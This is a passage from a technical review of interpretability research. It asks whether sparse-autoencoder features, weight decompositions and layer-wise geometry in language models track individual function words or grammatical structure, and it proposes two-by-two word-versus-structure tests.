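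The evidence for these word-class features is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. The retraining experiment used layer 25, but the content-word features appear mainly in the early layers. The number of features just above the 10 percent threshold fluctuates in those layers, which Sun and colleagues attribute to variation in SAE training. They tested the word-class features only by correlation, so we don't know from this work how steering or removing one would affect the model.

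Context-binding features show why we shouldn't read too much into where a dense feature fires. They are active over long runs of text, so if one fires on "the", the word itself probably has little to do with it. What they represent also changes with the text. One pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one article, then healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and had a language model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the best-scoring pairs, the judge was unsure 2 to 5 percent of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

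### Taking apart the weights

An SAE takes apart the vector at a token, so it describes what information is present there. Bushnaq and colleagues take apart the weight matrices that turn one vector into another, so their components describe operations. They write each matrix $W$ as approximately a sum of simple pieces, which gives, for an incoming vector $\mathbf{x}$,

$$W\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\,(\mathbf{v}_c \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

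Component $c$ measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points along $\mathbf{v}_c$ and writes $\mathbf{u}_c$ in proportion to that amount. The model uses about 10,000 components in total, of which about 205 matter on an average token.

A second network estimates each component's causal importance on every token, from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, removing the component, wholly or partly, should not change the model's output. This should hold for any combination of unimportant components, and an adversarial procedure searches for the combinations that change the output most. This requirement discourages splitting one of the model's operations into several components. For example, if the model had a single operation for "the" but the method split it into a law component and a chemistry component, turning on the chemistry component in a contract would change the output.

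This seems to work in their tests, where an eightfold increase in the number of available components left the number in use at about 6,500 to 7,000. Bushnaq and colleagues compared this with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input. In a transcoder with about 4,000 directions, 57 percent of the features had more than one close match in a version with about 32,000. The corresponding figure for the smallest and largest weight decompositions was 2.7 percent. They didn't count function words separately. The importance measure also isn't fully reliable, because components it labels unimportant can be removed in most ways, but not all, without changing the output much. The output stays fairly close to the original after 20 steps of adversarial search but changes drastically after 160.

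The method's main advantage for function words is that it separates whether a component is active from whether the model uses it. One component in the second layer is strongly active on many linking verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems". It usually matters in "it was announced" or "there was a risk", but not in "he was excited", because of how attention works. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, and reads information from those that match. The linking-verb component contributes to the query, so it has an effect only if an earlier token supplies a suitable key. Two components provide such keys, the one for "it" and another that responds to "there", "here" and "it". An SAE feature's strength is closer to a measure of activity than of use, so a similar SAE feature could fire on "was" in sentences where the model doesn't use it.

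Bushnaq and colleagues describe this behaviour as detecting constructions such as "there is a problem" and "it is unusual", in which "there" and "it" refer to nothing. But the component for "it" also responds in "it is mine", where "it" refers to something, and the model sometimes attends from a linking verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A simple search for certain earlier words explains these errors better than a representation of the construction does.

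None of the components in their main case studies responds to all function words and no content words. The one that comes closest to separating the two classes is a component in the third layer that responds mainly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it has full importance on "do" and on the first "like" but none on the second, which is a preposition. Its activation is 12.7 and 19.1 on the two verbs and 2.9 on the preposition. Both uses of "like" are spelled the same, so the component must be using context to distinguish them. However, this is only one sentence, and verbs are only part of the content-word class.

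The broad components don't group words by the usual grammatical categories. One in the second layer matters on 16 percent of tokens and responds to brackets, punctuation and line breaks as well as common words such as "the" and "and". It helps most of that layer's attention heads attend to recent commas and full stops. Like the "syntactic glue" component in the last layer, it fits the wider category of function tokens better than that of function words.

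The same model has components that carry the meaning of content words. One responds to women's names and other text about women, though also to some scientific text. It feeds a path that helps the model predict "her" after "The princess lost". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed a later component on that path, the top prediction became "his". So information from a content word can determine which function word comes next, and a component active just before "her" may carry the meaning of "princess" rather than anything about pronouns.

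### Two automatic labels

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, labels a feature in layer 1 of Pythia-70M "prepositions and articles in the text" and one in layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B "common conjunctions, articles, and other function words that indicate relationships between concepts". GPT-4o-mini wrote both labels. Neither entry lists any text on which the feature fires, so readers can't use top examples to check whether these are the word-class features the labels suggest.

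The firing rates are also reason for doubt. The Pythia feature's rate rounds to 0.000 percent, and the Llama feature's is 0.001 percent, or about one token in 100,000. Function words are so common that a general feature for them would fire thousands of times more often. These two features may respond to function words only in some very rare context, or the labels may be wrong.

Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that each feature would make more likely. For the Pythia feature, they include "Biosciences", "entrepreneur" and "footage". For the Llama feature, they are mostly word fragments such as "plib" and "rex". Neither list has an obvious connection to grammar. Top examples would have helped, but they show only a feature's strongest activations. This is one reason automatic labels can mislead.

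### The two groups side by side

The empty cells below mark comparisons that none of these studies measured. The entries on topics describe individual cases because none of the studies counted topics for each group.

| | Function-word features | Content-word features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of trigger words | from one ("it") to a broad mix of function words and punctuation | from words about one subject (women) to content words in general |
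| Spread over topics | wide for "it" and for conjunctions; narrow for the split "the" features | narrow for words about women; wide for the meaningful-word features |
| Frequency of firing | 16 percent and over 25 percent of tokens for two broad components that include punctuation | over 10 percent of tokens for the dense meaningful-word features |
| Ease of labelling | | |
| Effect when steered | | |

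## How can a feature for a word be told from a feature for structure?

The clearest way to tell them apart is to vary the word and the structure separately. A feature for the word "that" should fire on "that" in any kind of clause, whereas a feature for relative clauses should fire on "that", "which" and "who", but only where they open a relative clause. Researchers more often use quicker measures, such as the number of different tokens a feature fires on or its automatically generated label. These work on thousands of features at once, but they can't separate word from structure when the words come from a small closed class.

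### Token concentration and entropy

If nearly all of a feature's activity falls on a few tokens, it may be detecting those tokens and nothing else. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, measure this with token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. Let $A_t$ be the feature's strength summed over every occurrence of token $t$. Then

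$$p_t = \frac{A_t}{\sum_s A_s}, \qquad C = \sum_{t \in T_{30}} p_t$$

where $T_{30}$ contains the 30 tokens on which the feature's average strength is highest. Ma and colleagues treat a value above 0.5 as high. Because the ranking uses average strength, a feature that fires strongly on dozens of rare words and weakly on every "the" can score low even if "the" supplies most of its total activation.

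Ma and colleagues also report normalised entropy, which takes in the whole vocabulary $V$. *TopK Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for the entropy of a single neuron's activity over tokens. Dividing by the largest possible value, $\log|V|$, puts it on a scale from 0 (all activity on one token) to 1 (activity spread evenly over every token):

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log |V|}\sum_{t \in V} p_t \log p_t$$

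The table applies both measures to four invented features, using GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

| Invented feature | Concentration | Normalised entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fires on every "that" | 1 | 0 |
| fires on "that" only where it opens a relative clause | 1 | 0 |
| fires at the start of any subordinate clause, evenly over 20 words | 1 | 0.28 |
| fires on plural nouns, evenly over 5,000 of them | 0.006 | 0.79 |

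The first two features get identical scores, although only one of them depends on grammar. The third is a true clause-boundary feature, but it also has the highest possible concentration, because only a few dozen English words mark the start of such clauses. The plural-noun feature looks far more abstract on both measures only because English has thousands of nouns. High entropy isn't evidence of a grammatical feature either, since a feature for legal text fires on words of every kind.

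### Varying the word and the structure

"That" and "which" can each open a relative clause or a clause that completes a verb such as "said" or "asked", so the two words and two structures form a two-by-two design. "The dog that" shares its word with "the vet said that" but has a different structure, and it shares its structure with "the dog which". The fourth case is the interrogative "which" in "the vet asked which".

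The activations below are invented and are for the last word of each phrase. The word effect is the average for "that" minus the average for "which". The structure effect is the average for the two relative clauses minus the average for the other two phrases.

| Invented feature | the dog that | the vet said that | the dog which | the vet asked which | Word effect | Structure effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
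| Word detector | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Structure feature | 6.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Relative "that" only | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A feature in the last row responds only when both the word and the structure are present. It could be part of a relative-clause feature that the SAE has split by word, or part of a "that" feature that the SAE has split by context. Bushnaq and colleagues' component responded to "like" as a verb but not as a preposition, which suggests that it depends on the word's role. Testing whether it also depends on the word itself would require different words in the same role.

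In a decoder, the cue that distinguishes the structures must come before the word. "The report that the committee wrote" and "the report that the committee lied" would not work as a pair because they are identical through "that", so every feature has the same strength at that word. Even a perfect relative-clause feature would show no structure effect and would look like a word detector. "Said" and "the dog" avoid this problem because they come before "that".

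However, when the cue is on the left, a feature that seems to track structure may only be tracking the preceding word. In the example, "that" follows a noun in one phrase and a verb in the other, so a feature for "the word after a noun" would produce the same numbers as the structure feature. One remedy is to keep the preceding word the same and move the cue one word further back, as in "the house in which" and "she asked in which". Another is to include nouns that usually take a complement clause. A relative-clause feature should respond much less to "the fact that" than to "the dog that", even though "that" follows a noun in both. If the feature responds in the same way after many different cues that lead to the same structure, no single neighbouring word can explain the response.

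A feature for structure can only track the structure the model expects. "The vet said that" could continue with "yesterday", which would make "that" a pronoun, and in "told the dog that", the word "that" may introduce either a relative clause or the content of what someone told the dog. An intermediate activation in such cases might reflect uncertainty about the structure, so it isn't necessarily evidence that the feature fails to track it. The phrases being compared should also match in length, because some features track distance from the start of the text. Ma and colleagues use a similar test for reasoning features, inserting a feature's trigger words into text that contains no reasoning and rewording passages that do.

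### A function-word effect that did not hold up

A clear pattern in one set of text may not carry over to another. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, found what looked like a function-word effect and then tested it further. The question was how often a linear map could replace a layer's MLP. For every token, Balogh measured the cost of the replacement as

$$\delta = L_{\text{linear}} - L_{\text{full}}$$

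where $L$ is the model's prediction loss. A simple classifier, called a gate, then learned to pick out the tokens on which the linear map would do.

The direction that the gate learned correlated with whether a token was a function word. The correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.62 in absolute value across the layers of GPT-2 Medium, and it reached 0.70 in other models. But this doesn't mean that function words need the full MLP and content words don't. When Balogh compared function-word status with the measured effect of not using the full MLP on 50,000 tokens, the correlation was 0.002 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 23. Thirteen token properties, including frequency and part of speech, together explained at most 1.3 percent of the variation in that effect in the three layers that Balogh reports.

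Balogh also listed 221 tokens on which the linear map did much worse than the MLP, on average, in one set of Wikipedia articles. In other Wikipedia articles, 149 of them occurred often enough to measure. The gap was still large for only 31.5 percent of these, and for 26.8 percent the linear map now did better than the MLP. The correlation between the old and new gaps was 0.04. In fiction the correlation was −0.06, and the gap fell from 0.37 to 0.06 for "on" and from 0.37 to 0.15 for "since".

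This second test has two weaknesses. It concerned individual tokens, so it doesn't directly show that the gate's correlation with function words disappears in other text. Balogh also picked the tokens for their high costs, in some cases measured on only about ten occurrences, so many of the costs would have been lower on new text by chance alone.

Balogh argues that function words appear in more predictable contexts than content words do, and that the gate responds to those contexts. To test this, Balogh trained one gate on the token's starting vector and another on everything the network had added to it. In layer 23, the first gate scored 0.567, the second scored 0.605, and a gate with access to both scored 0.609, where 0.5 is chance. These scores favour context, though all three gates predict poorly. A gate based on token type scored 0.607, so word categories may carry more of the signal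 than Balogh concludes.

A feature's apparent preference for function words could arise in the same way, even though the gate isn't an SAE feature. Repeating the two-by-two comparison with sentences from several kinds of text would help rule this out. Checking the feature's effect on the model's predictions would also help, because the gate's function-word pattern failed that test.

### Removing, steering and reading the weights

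A feature can pass the two-by-two test and still make no difference to the model. Two kinds of intervention address this. In the notation used for SAEs earlier, removing feature $i$ at a token changes the activation vector to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

and steering with strength $\alpha$ changes it to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Removing a feature can show that the model uses it in a given sentence. If we remove the invented structure feature at "the dog that", the model might become less likely to continue with a verb such as "barked", which fits a relative clause but not the clause after "said that". This alone wouldn't show that the feature represents relative clauses, because removing a word detector for "that" could have the same effect if the model uses the word to recognise the clause. If removal has no effect, the result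 is also ambiguous, because other features may carry the same information, especially if the SAE has split one feature into several.

Steering can show that a direction is able to produce an effect. Adding the structure feature at "the vet said that" should make "barked" more likely as the next word, even though nothing in the sentence calls for a relative clause. But the model's response to steering may have little to do with how it normally uses the direction. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong steering with standard SAE features often makes the model repeat particular tokens. If steering with a "that" feature only produces more "that"s, it therefore gives little evidence about whether the feature represents clause structure.

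One can also predict a feature's effects from the weights, without running any text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* gives two scores for each feature $i$ and token $t$:

$$\text{in}_i(t) = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_t, \qquad \text{out}_i(t) = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i) \cdot \mathbf{u}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the row of the SAE's weights $W_e$ that determines the feature's strength, $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the model's initial vector for token $t$, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the vector it uses to score $t$ as the next token. $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the rescaling step before that scoring. The first score estimates which tokens switch the feature on, and the second estimates which next tokens the feature promotes.

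The paper then looks for features that promote a coherent group of tokens. The top ten tokens have to resemble one another in spelling and in the model's vectors, and a few tokens have to stand out clearly from the rest. On average across layers, 24 percent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B meet these conditions, although the thresholds are partly a matter of choice. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "your", "yours" and their equivalents in other languages. The contexts in which it fires might suggest something quite different, because the feature acts on the next word.

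Removing features confirmed many of these predictions. The paper tested 100 such features from each of several layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing each one while the model processed the text on which it fired most strongly. It paired each with a feature of similar size that fired at the same position but didn't meet the conditions. The selected feature had the larger effect on its own top token in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. Its median effect on that token's score, before conversion to a probability, was 0.8 to 7.1 depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature.

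For a word such as "that", the weights are less informative. The model starts from the same token vector whether "that" follows "said" or "the dog", so the input score can't distinguish the first and third rows of the invented table. Attention adds any information about the clause later. The output score may help if a feature for relative clauses promotes certain verbs, but a feature for a grammatical expectation could promote hundreds of possible next words slightly, and it would then fail the coherence conditions.

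To find roles that the token scores miss, the paper also calculates how each feature would affect attention in the next layer. A feature can change which tokens its own token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to its token. For example, a clause feature could make a later verb attend more strongly to "that". The calculation covers only the next layer, though, and an experiment is still needed to show that a possible effect on attention matters.

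### Automatic labels and random networks

A language model generates automatic labels from texts on which a feature fires. Researchers usually check a label by marking some tokens in a text and asking a language model whether the marked tokens fit the label. This check is poor at distinguishing a feature for a word from a feature for structure. If a feature fires only on relative "that", the label "the word *that*" will still score well unless the examples where the feature does not fire include other uses of "that", which are rare in a random sample.

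Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that scores for feature labels don't always distinguish a trained model from a random one, which is a more basic problem. They compared Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained SAEs on both, had Llama-3.1-70B label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. But the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference for a one-layer model.

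Heap and colleagues ran a control experiment that helps explain the overlap. They gave every token a new random starting vector each time it occurred, and the label scores fell to about chance. In an ordinary random network, "that" always starts from the same vector, and the random layers preserve much of the difference between it and other words. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "that" in a network that has learned nothing about English, and the label "the word *that*" will be accurate.

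Token entropy did differ: features in most of the random networks tended to have lower entropy than those in the trained network, meaning that they fired on one or a few tokens, and entropy increased with depth only in the trained one. So entropy can help compare large groups of features, though it can't establish what a single function-word feature represents. It still needs a baseline, because the control with meaningless token vectors also had high entropy. Heap and colleagues claim only that good label scores don't show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, not that they find nothing more.

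### Do word features come from the model or the SAE?

Both the model and the SAE seem to contribute. The model's vectors contain a lot of information about the current word, and the SAE's training largely determines how many features represent it.

*Tokenized SAEs* compared the vectors at the end of 38,000 prompts with the vectors that the same models produce for single tokens on their own. The two were very similar in every model and layer it examined, and the prompt's last token was often among the closest matches. This similarity is present in the models' own vectors, before any SAE is applied. The paper also estimates that 35 to 45 percent of the features in one widely used SAE for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

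With the paper's lookup table for tokens, that share fell sharply, and fewer than 5 percent of features responded strongly to any single token. Human raters who didn't know which SAE a feature came from also judged the remaining features more complex. On a scale from 1 (single words) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for one type of SAE and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another, though they rated only 20 features from each. A count of word features in a standard SAE is therefore a poor guide to how much of the model's computation concerns individual words.

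Ma and colleagues suggest one reason why SAEs might favour words over the wider patterns that accompany them. They write an activation vector as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is a fixed direction for a cue word and $\mathbf{g}$ is a part that varies from text to text across $k-1$ other directions. They assume that the SAE already has the right directions, so that any loss comes from the penalty on feature strengths. A penalty of weight $\lambda$ then lowers each strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue pays this price once. The varying part consists of many small strengths, most of which disappear. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length of what survives is at most

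$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With invented values of $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100 other directions, the cue keeps 75 percent of its strength, and the varying part keeps at most 1.4 percent of its squared length.

Ma and colleagues had reasoning in mind and use the model to motivate their experiments. Whether it applies to clause structure depends on how a language model represents clauses. If the language model represents "this is a relative clause" with many directions that differ from sentence to sentence, an SAE would tend to lose that information and keep the word "that". But if the information has one direction of its own, the penalty treats it exactly as it treats a word.

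Word features also don't look like accidents of a particular training run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the features that recur when an SAE is retrained with a different random seed include those for single words, groups of synonyms and broader concepts. Features for punctuation, formatting and short fragments of words are among those that don't recur. Recurrence shows that something consistent in the data, the model or the SAE's training produces these features, but it can't show which, since a method that favours common words would do so with every seed.

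### Temporal SAEs

A standard SAE treats each token separately, although neighbouring tokens usually share a topic. Two methods, both called Temporal SAE, are designed to use this fact to separate slow-changing meaning from token-level detail.

Bhalla and colleagues divide the dictionary into two groups, with 20 percent of the features in a high-level group and the rest in a low-level one. Their training loss is, in simplified form,

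$$L = L_{\text{high}} + L_{\text{all}} + \alpha L_{\text{contrast}}$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the vector from the high-level features alone, and the second is the error when using all features. The third term is smaller when a token's high-level features are more similar to the previous token's than to those in other texts. The low-level features have no such constraint, so they pick up what changes from word to word.

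Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used the features to predict the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Their SAEs did considerably better than standard ones at predicting subject and question, and about as well at predicting part of speech. High-level features grouped tokens by subject and question, while low-level features grouped them by part of speech. Reconstruction was only slightly worse. In Pythia, their SAEs explained 94 percent of the variance, compared with 95 percent for the baseline SAEs.

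The high-level features also changed less between tokens, but the training rewards that, so the prediction results are better evidence. The balance between the groups also depends on the design. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from up to about 25 tokens earlier, accuracy rose by 11 points on identifying the question and fell by 10 points on part of speech.

In one of their examples, a feature labelled "transition words and phrases" was more active in replies that human raters had rejected as the more harmful of two. Bhalla and colleagues explain that the rejected replies tended to be longer and to comply with the request, whereas the chosen ones were often a single irrelevant sentence. So the difference probably has little to do with transitions themselves.

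Bhalla and colleagues measure syntax only through part of speech, which is the main limitation for function words. A detector for "the" predicts "article" perfectly without representing any structure, so their low-level group could consist largely of word detectors and still do well on this measure. The speed at which a feature changes does not separate words from structure either. A feature for being inside a relative clause might stay active for ten tokens, which would make it look more like a topic feature than a feature for the word "that".

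The other method, from *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026), splits each vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part that isn't. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80 percent of the variance in the current one. Their SAE for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed web text as well as the best standard SAE they tried. They also report that it correctly parses garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest the wrong structure, while standard SAEs have significant trouble doing so.

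This split suits the two-by-two design better because it separates what the earlier text implies from what the current word adds. But the expectation of a relative clause at "the dog that" depends on both "dog" and "that", so it could end up in either part. An experimenter would still need to compare "that" with "which", and "that" after "the dog" with "that" after "said", to learn what a feature in either part represents.

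## What changes from the early layers to the late ones?

In the early layers, the vector at a function word mostly reflects the word itself. In later layers it depends more on context, and in the last layers of a decoder it shifts towards representing the next word. This account combines several measures from different models. None of the studies tracks a single function-word feature through the network, which would be hard because each layer has its own SAE.

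### How much the vectors vary with context

Before SAEs, researchers compared whole vectors. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, did this for GPT-2, for the encoder BERT, and for ELMo, an older recurrent network that reads in both directions. For each word that occurred in at least five contexts, he measured self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between the word's vectors $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$ at one layer:

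$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j} \cos(\mathbf{x}_j, \mathbf{x}_k)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The raw value can mislead because even unrelated words have vectors that point in similar directions in these models. In GPT-2, two random words have an average similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words at the same layer from the raw value.

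After this correction, self-similarity fell from the lower layers to the upper ones in all three models. In GPT-2's last layer, two uses of the same word were hardly more alike than two random words. Stopwords had some of the lowest scores at every layer, and the five lowest in ELMo were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to". This surprised Ethayarajh because these words have few meanings. He concluded that how much a word's vectors vary depends mainly on the variety of contexts it appears in.

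This can be true even though *Tokenized SAEs* found that the vector at the end of a prompt closely resembles the vector of its last token alone. Two uses of "the" can differ a great deal and still resemble each other more than either resembles "submarine", so the word stays recognisable while context supplies most of the variation.

Low self-similarity doesn't show what the context adds to a word's vector. For "the", it could add a clause type, a topic or a prediction. If a model added the same large topic component to every word in a sentence, those words' vectors would resemble one another. In BERT and ELMo, vectors for words in the same sentence were generally more alike than vectors for random words, but in most layers of GPT-2 they were not.

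Word frequency may also explain part of the stopword result. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compares BERT's cosine similarities with human judgements and finds that cosine understates how similar a frequent word's uses are across contexts, even after controlling for multiple meanings. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) reports the same problem in BERT's final layer, and finds it worse when the two contexts are similar. Stopwords are the most frequent words, so their vectors may be less context-dependent than the cosines suggest.

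### Two measures of the space around a token

Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, use measures based on which tokens lie close together. They ran 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words through two encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa-large, and two decoders, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They count determiners, pronouns and prepositions as function words, and nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as content words. They treat names separately and leave out conjunctions and auxiliaries, so their results don't cover "but" or "was".

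The first measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the vectors in a region vary. A wire coiled through a room takes up three dimensions, but one number is enough to give a position along it. To estimate the dimension, Vallisa and colleagues count a token's neighbours within some distance, then shrink that distance to a fraction $\tau$ and count again. When the distance is halved, half of the neighbours remain if the points lie along a line, a quarter if they lie on a sheet, and an eighth if they fill a solid. In $d$ dimensions the share that remains is $\tau^d$, which gives

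$$\hat{d} = \frac{\log(\bar{k}_A / \bar{k}_B)}{\log \tau}$$

where $\bar{k}_B$ and $\bar{k}_A$ are the average counts before and after shrinking. With invented numbers, if halving the distance cuts the average count from 32 to 2, the dimension is 4.

For determiners, Vallisa and colleagues average the counts over determiners only, but the counted neighbours can be words of any class, so the result describes the region where determiners lie. They read a high value as a sign that the words there can vary in many ways at once, and a low value as a sign that something constrains them.

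Two regions can have the same dimension and contain quite different tokens, so the second measure, information imbalance, tracks who the neighbours are. It takes each token's nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and checks how near that neighbour is in layer $B$:

$$\Delta_p(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{|S_p|}\sum_{i \in S_p} r^B\big(i,\, j^A(i)\big)$$

Here $S_p$ is the set of tokens in word class $p$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, $j^A(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of token $i$ in layer $A$, and $r^B$ is that neighbour's rank by distance in layer $B$. In a text of 1,200 tokens, the value is about 0.002 if every token has the same nearest neighbour in both layers, 0.05 if the average rank is 30, and about 1 if the neighbours in the two layers are unrelated.

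In the early layers, the nearest neighbour of one "the" is probably another "the". In later layers, it might be the noun that follows or a "this" in a similar phrase, which would increase the imbalance relative to the first layer.

### Where function words expand and contract

Vallisa and colleagues computed both measures at every layer. The table shows where the intrinsic dimension peaks and falls.

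| Model | Function words | Other words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT (encoder) | broad plateau in the middle layers; determiners drop sharply at layer 16 | content words peak after the plateau |
| BigBird (encoder) | determiners and pronouns decline over the first half, then peak at layer 13 | names follow determiners and pronouns; the peak at 13 is shared |
| Gemma-2-2B (decoder) | peaks at layers 6 and 11–13 | verbs and adverbs peak with the function words, nouns and adjectives later |
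| Llama-3.2-3B (decoder) | prepositions peak first, at layer 4; determiners and pronouns peak at 9, 15 and 19 | adverbs also peak at 9, and all classes at 15 |

They summarise this as function words expanding earlier and collapsing sooner than content words. In their interpretation, the model's representation of a function word first expands to accommodate the many structures the word can enter, then compresses once the model has identified which one applies.

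The summary fits ModernBERT best. In Gemma, the early group includes verbs and adverbs, so the division isn't between function words and content words. In Llama, determiners and pronouns peak a second time after the peak that all classes share. In BigBird, they decline at first, which Vallisa and colleagues attribute to that model's different training. In all four models, though, the word classes differ most in the early and middle layers and become more alike in the last ones.

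### Why encoders and decoders differ

On the second measure, function words in the encoders kept their first-layer neighbours better than other word classes did. In the decoders, however, function words' middle-layer neighbours matched their first-layer ones less than those of any other class.

Vallisa and colleagues attribute this to which words each model can access. An encoder has access to the noun when it processes "the", so little is left to reorganise later. A decoder processes "the" before the noun, and they argue that it can establish the relation only once it has processed the noun, which is where they see the reorganisation.

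This explanation works for encoders but not for decoders. Under causal attention, the vector at "the" in "the committee" receives no information from "committee" in any layer, so the relation between the two words can't reorganise the neighbours of "the". The change must come from the words to the left, including any prediction the model builds from them. Perhaps a decoder moves "the" closer to other tokens after which it predicts a similar next word, but neither measure tests this.

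Vallisa and colleagues say that a decoder's last layer encodes the upcoming token rather than the role of the current one. So when they relate dimension to neighbour change, they compare each decoder layer with the first layer, but each layer of the encoders, which mix in context almost immediately, with the last. The two measures are often significantly correlated, though in encoders mainly for function words. But values at adjacent layers tend to be similar, so two smooth curves over a couple of dozen layers can correlate strongly without much connection between them.

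### Recognising function words from geometry alone

To see how much the measures reveal about grammar, Vallisa and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell function words from content words. It received each token's dimension and neighbour ranks at every layer, but not the word itself. As a control, they shuffled each token's values. The table gives the accuracy on 2,000 held-out tokens, averaged over 20 runs.

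| Model | Both measures | Dimension only | Neighbours only | Shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT | 0.814 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.667 |
| BigBird | 0.811 | 0.790 | 0.676 | 0.615 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.603 | 0.616 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.608 |
| All four combined | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.830 | 0.593 |

The combined classifier also had an F1 score of 0.830, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for single models. F1 combines the share of function words that the classifier finds with the share of its function-word guesses that are right. The precision and recall figures imply that about 37 percent of the tokens were function words, so guessing "content word" every time would be right about 63 percent of the time. An accuracy of 0.80 is clearly better, but it still means that one token in five is misclassified. The best result needs features from four models, so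 it doesn't describe what any one model encodes.

In Gemma, the neighbour measure alone did no better than the shuffled control, and adding it to the dimension didn't help. The measure was useful in Llama, but the Gemma result weakens the case that neighbour changes track grammatical role in decoders generally. Identifying the exact word class, out of seven, was harder. Single models reached accuracies of 0.36 to 0.41, and all four together reached 0.53, compared with 0.17 for shuffled features.

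Vallisa and colleagues conclude that the geometry encodes a word's grammatical role regardless of which word it is. Word frequency could also explain their result. A text of 1,200 words may contain 60 copies of "the" and one of "submarine", so in the early layers each "the" has dozens of near-identical neighbours and "submarine" has none. A classifier could use this difference without any information about grammar, and none of the classifier's four versions holds frequency constant. The same imbalance might explain some of the differences in timing between word classes. Comparing "the" with content words that occur equally often in the same text would help distinguish the effects of frequency from those of grammatical role.

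This test left out names because, unlike other content words, they keep much the same neighbours throughout the network. In BigBird, the dimension of names follows that of determiners and pronouns. Sun and colleagues' pair of features in layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B also grouped names with function words, so models may not separate function words from content words exactly as grammarians do.

### Function words take on the topic

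If function words absorb context as they move up the network, their vectors should carry information in later layers that the words themselves lack. Vallisa and colleagues tested this on 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties, using labels that Claude Opus 4.8 assigned and a clinician checked. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of an abstract's function words and trained a classifier to predict the specialty from that average. They did the same for content words.

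They used only the two encoders. Content words predicted the specialty well from the earliest layers, as expected with words like "tumour" in the text. Function words were much less accurate in those layers. Around layer 19 in both models, accuracy rose for both groups but much more steeply for function words, which ended up predicting the specialty almost as well as content words.

So by the upper layers of these encoders, function words collectively carry a good deal of information about the topic. Vallisa and colleagues also suggest that a function word acquires meaning by attaching to the phrase it governs, so that "the" in "the tumour" takes on some of the meaning of "tumour". Their experiment can't show this, because the specialty is a property of the whole abstract, and attention could have brought information about it to "the" from the title sentence or any technical term. A better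 test would take two phrases from the same abstract, such as "the tumour" and "the questionnaire", and check whether the vector at "the" predicts which noun follows.

An abstract contains dozens of function words, and averaging over them could turn a faint trace of the topic in each into a clear signal. The result therefore doesn't show that a feature firing on a single "of" is likely to represent oncology.

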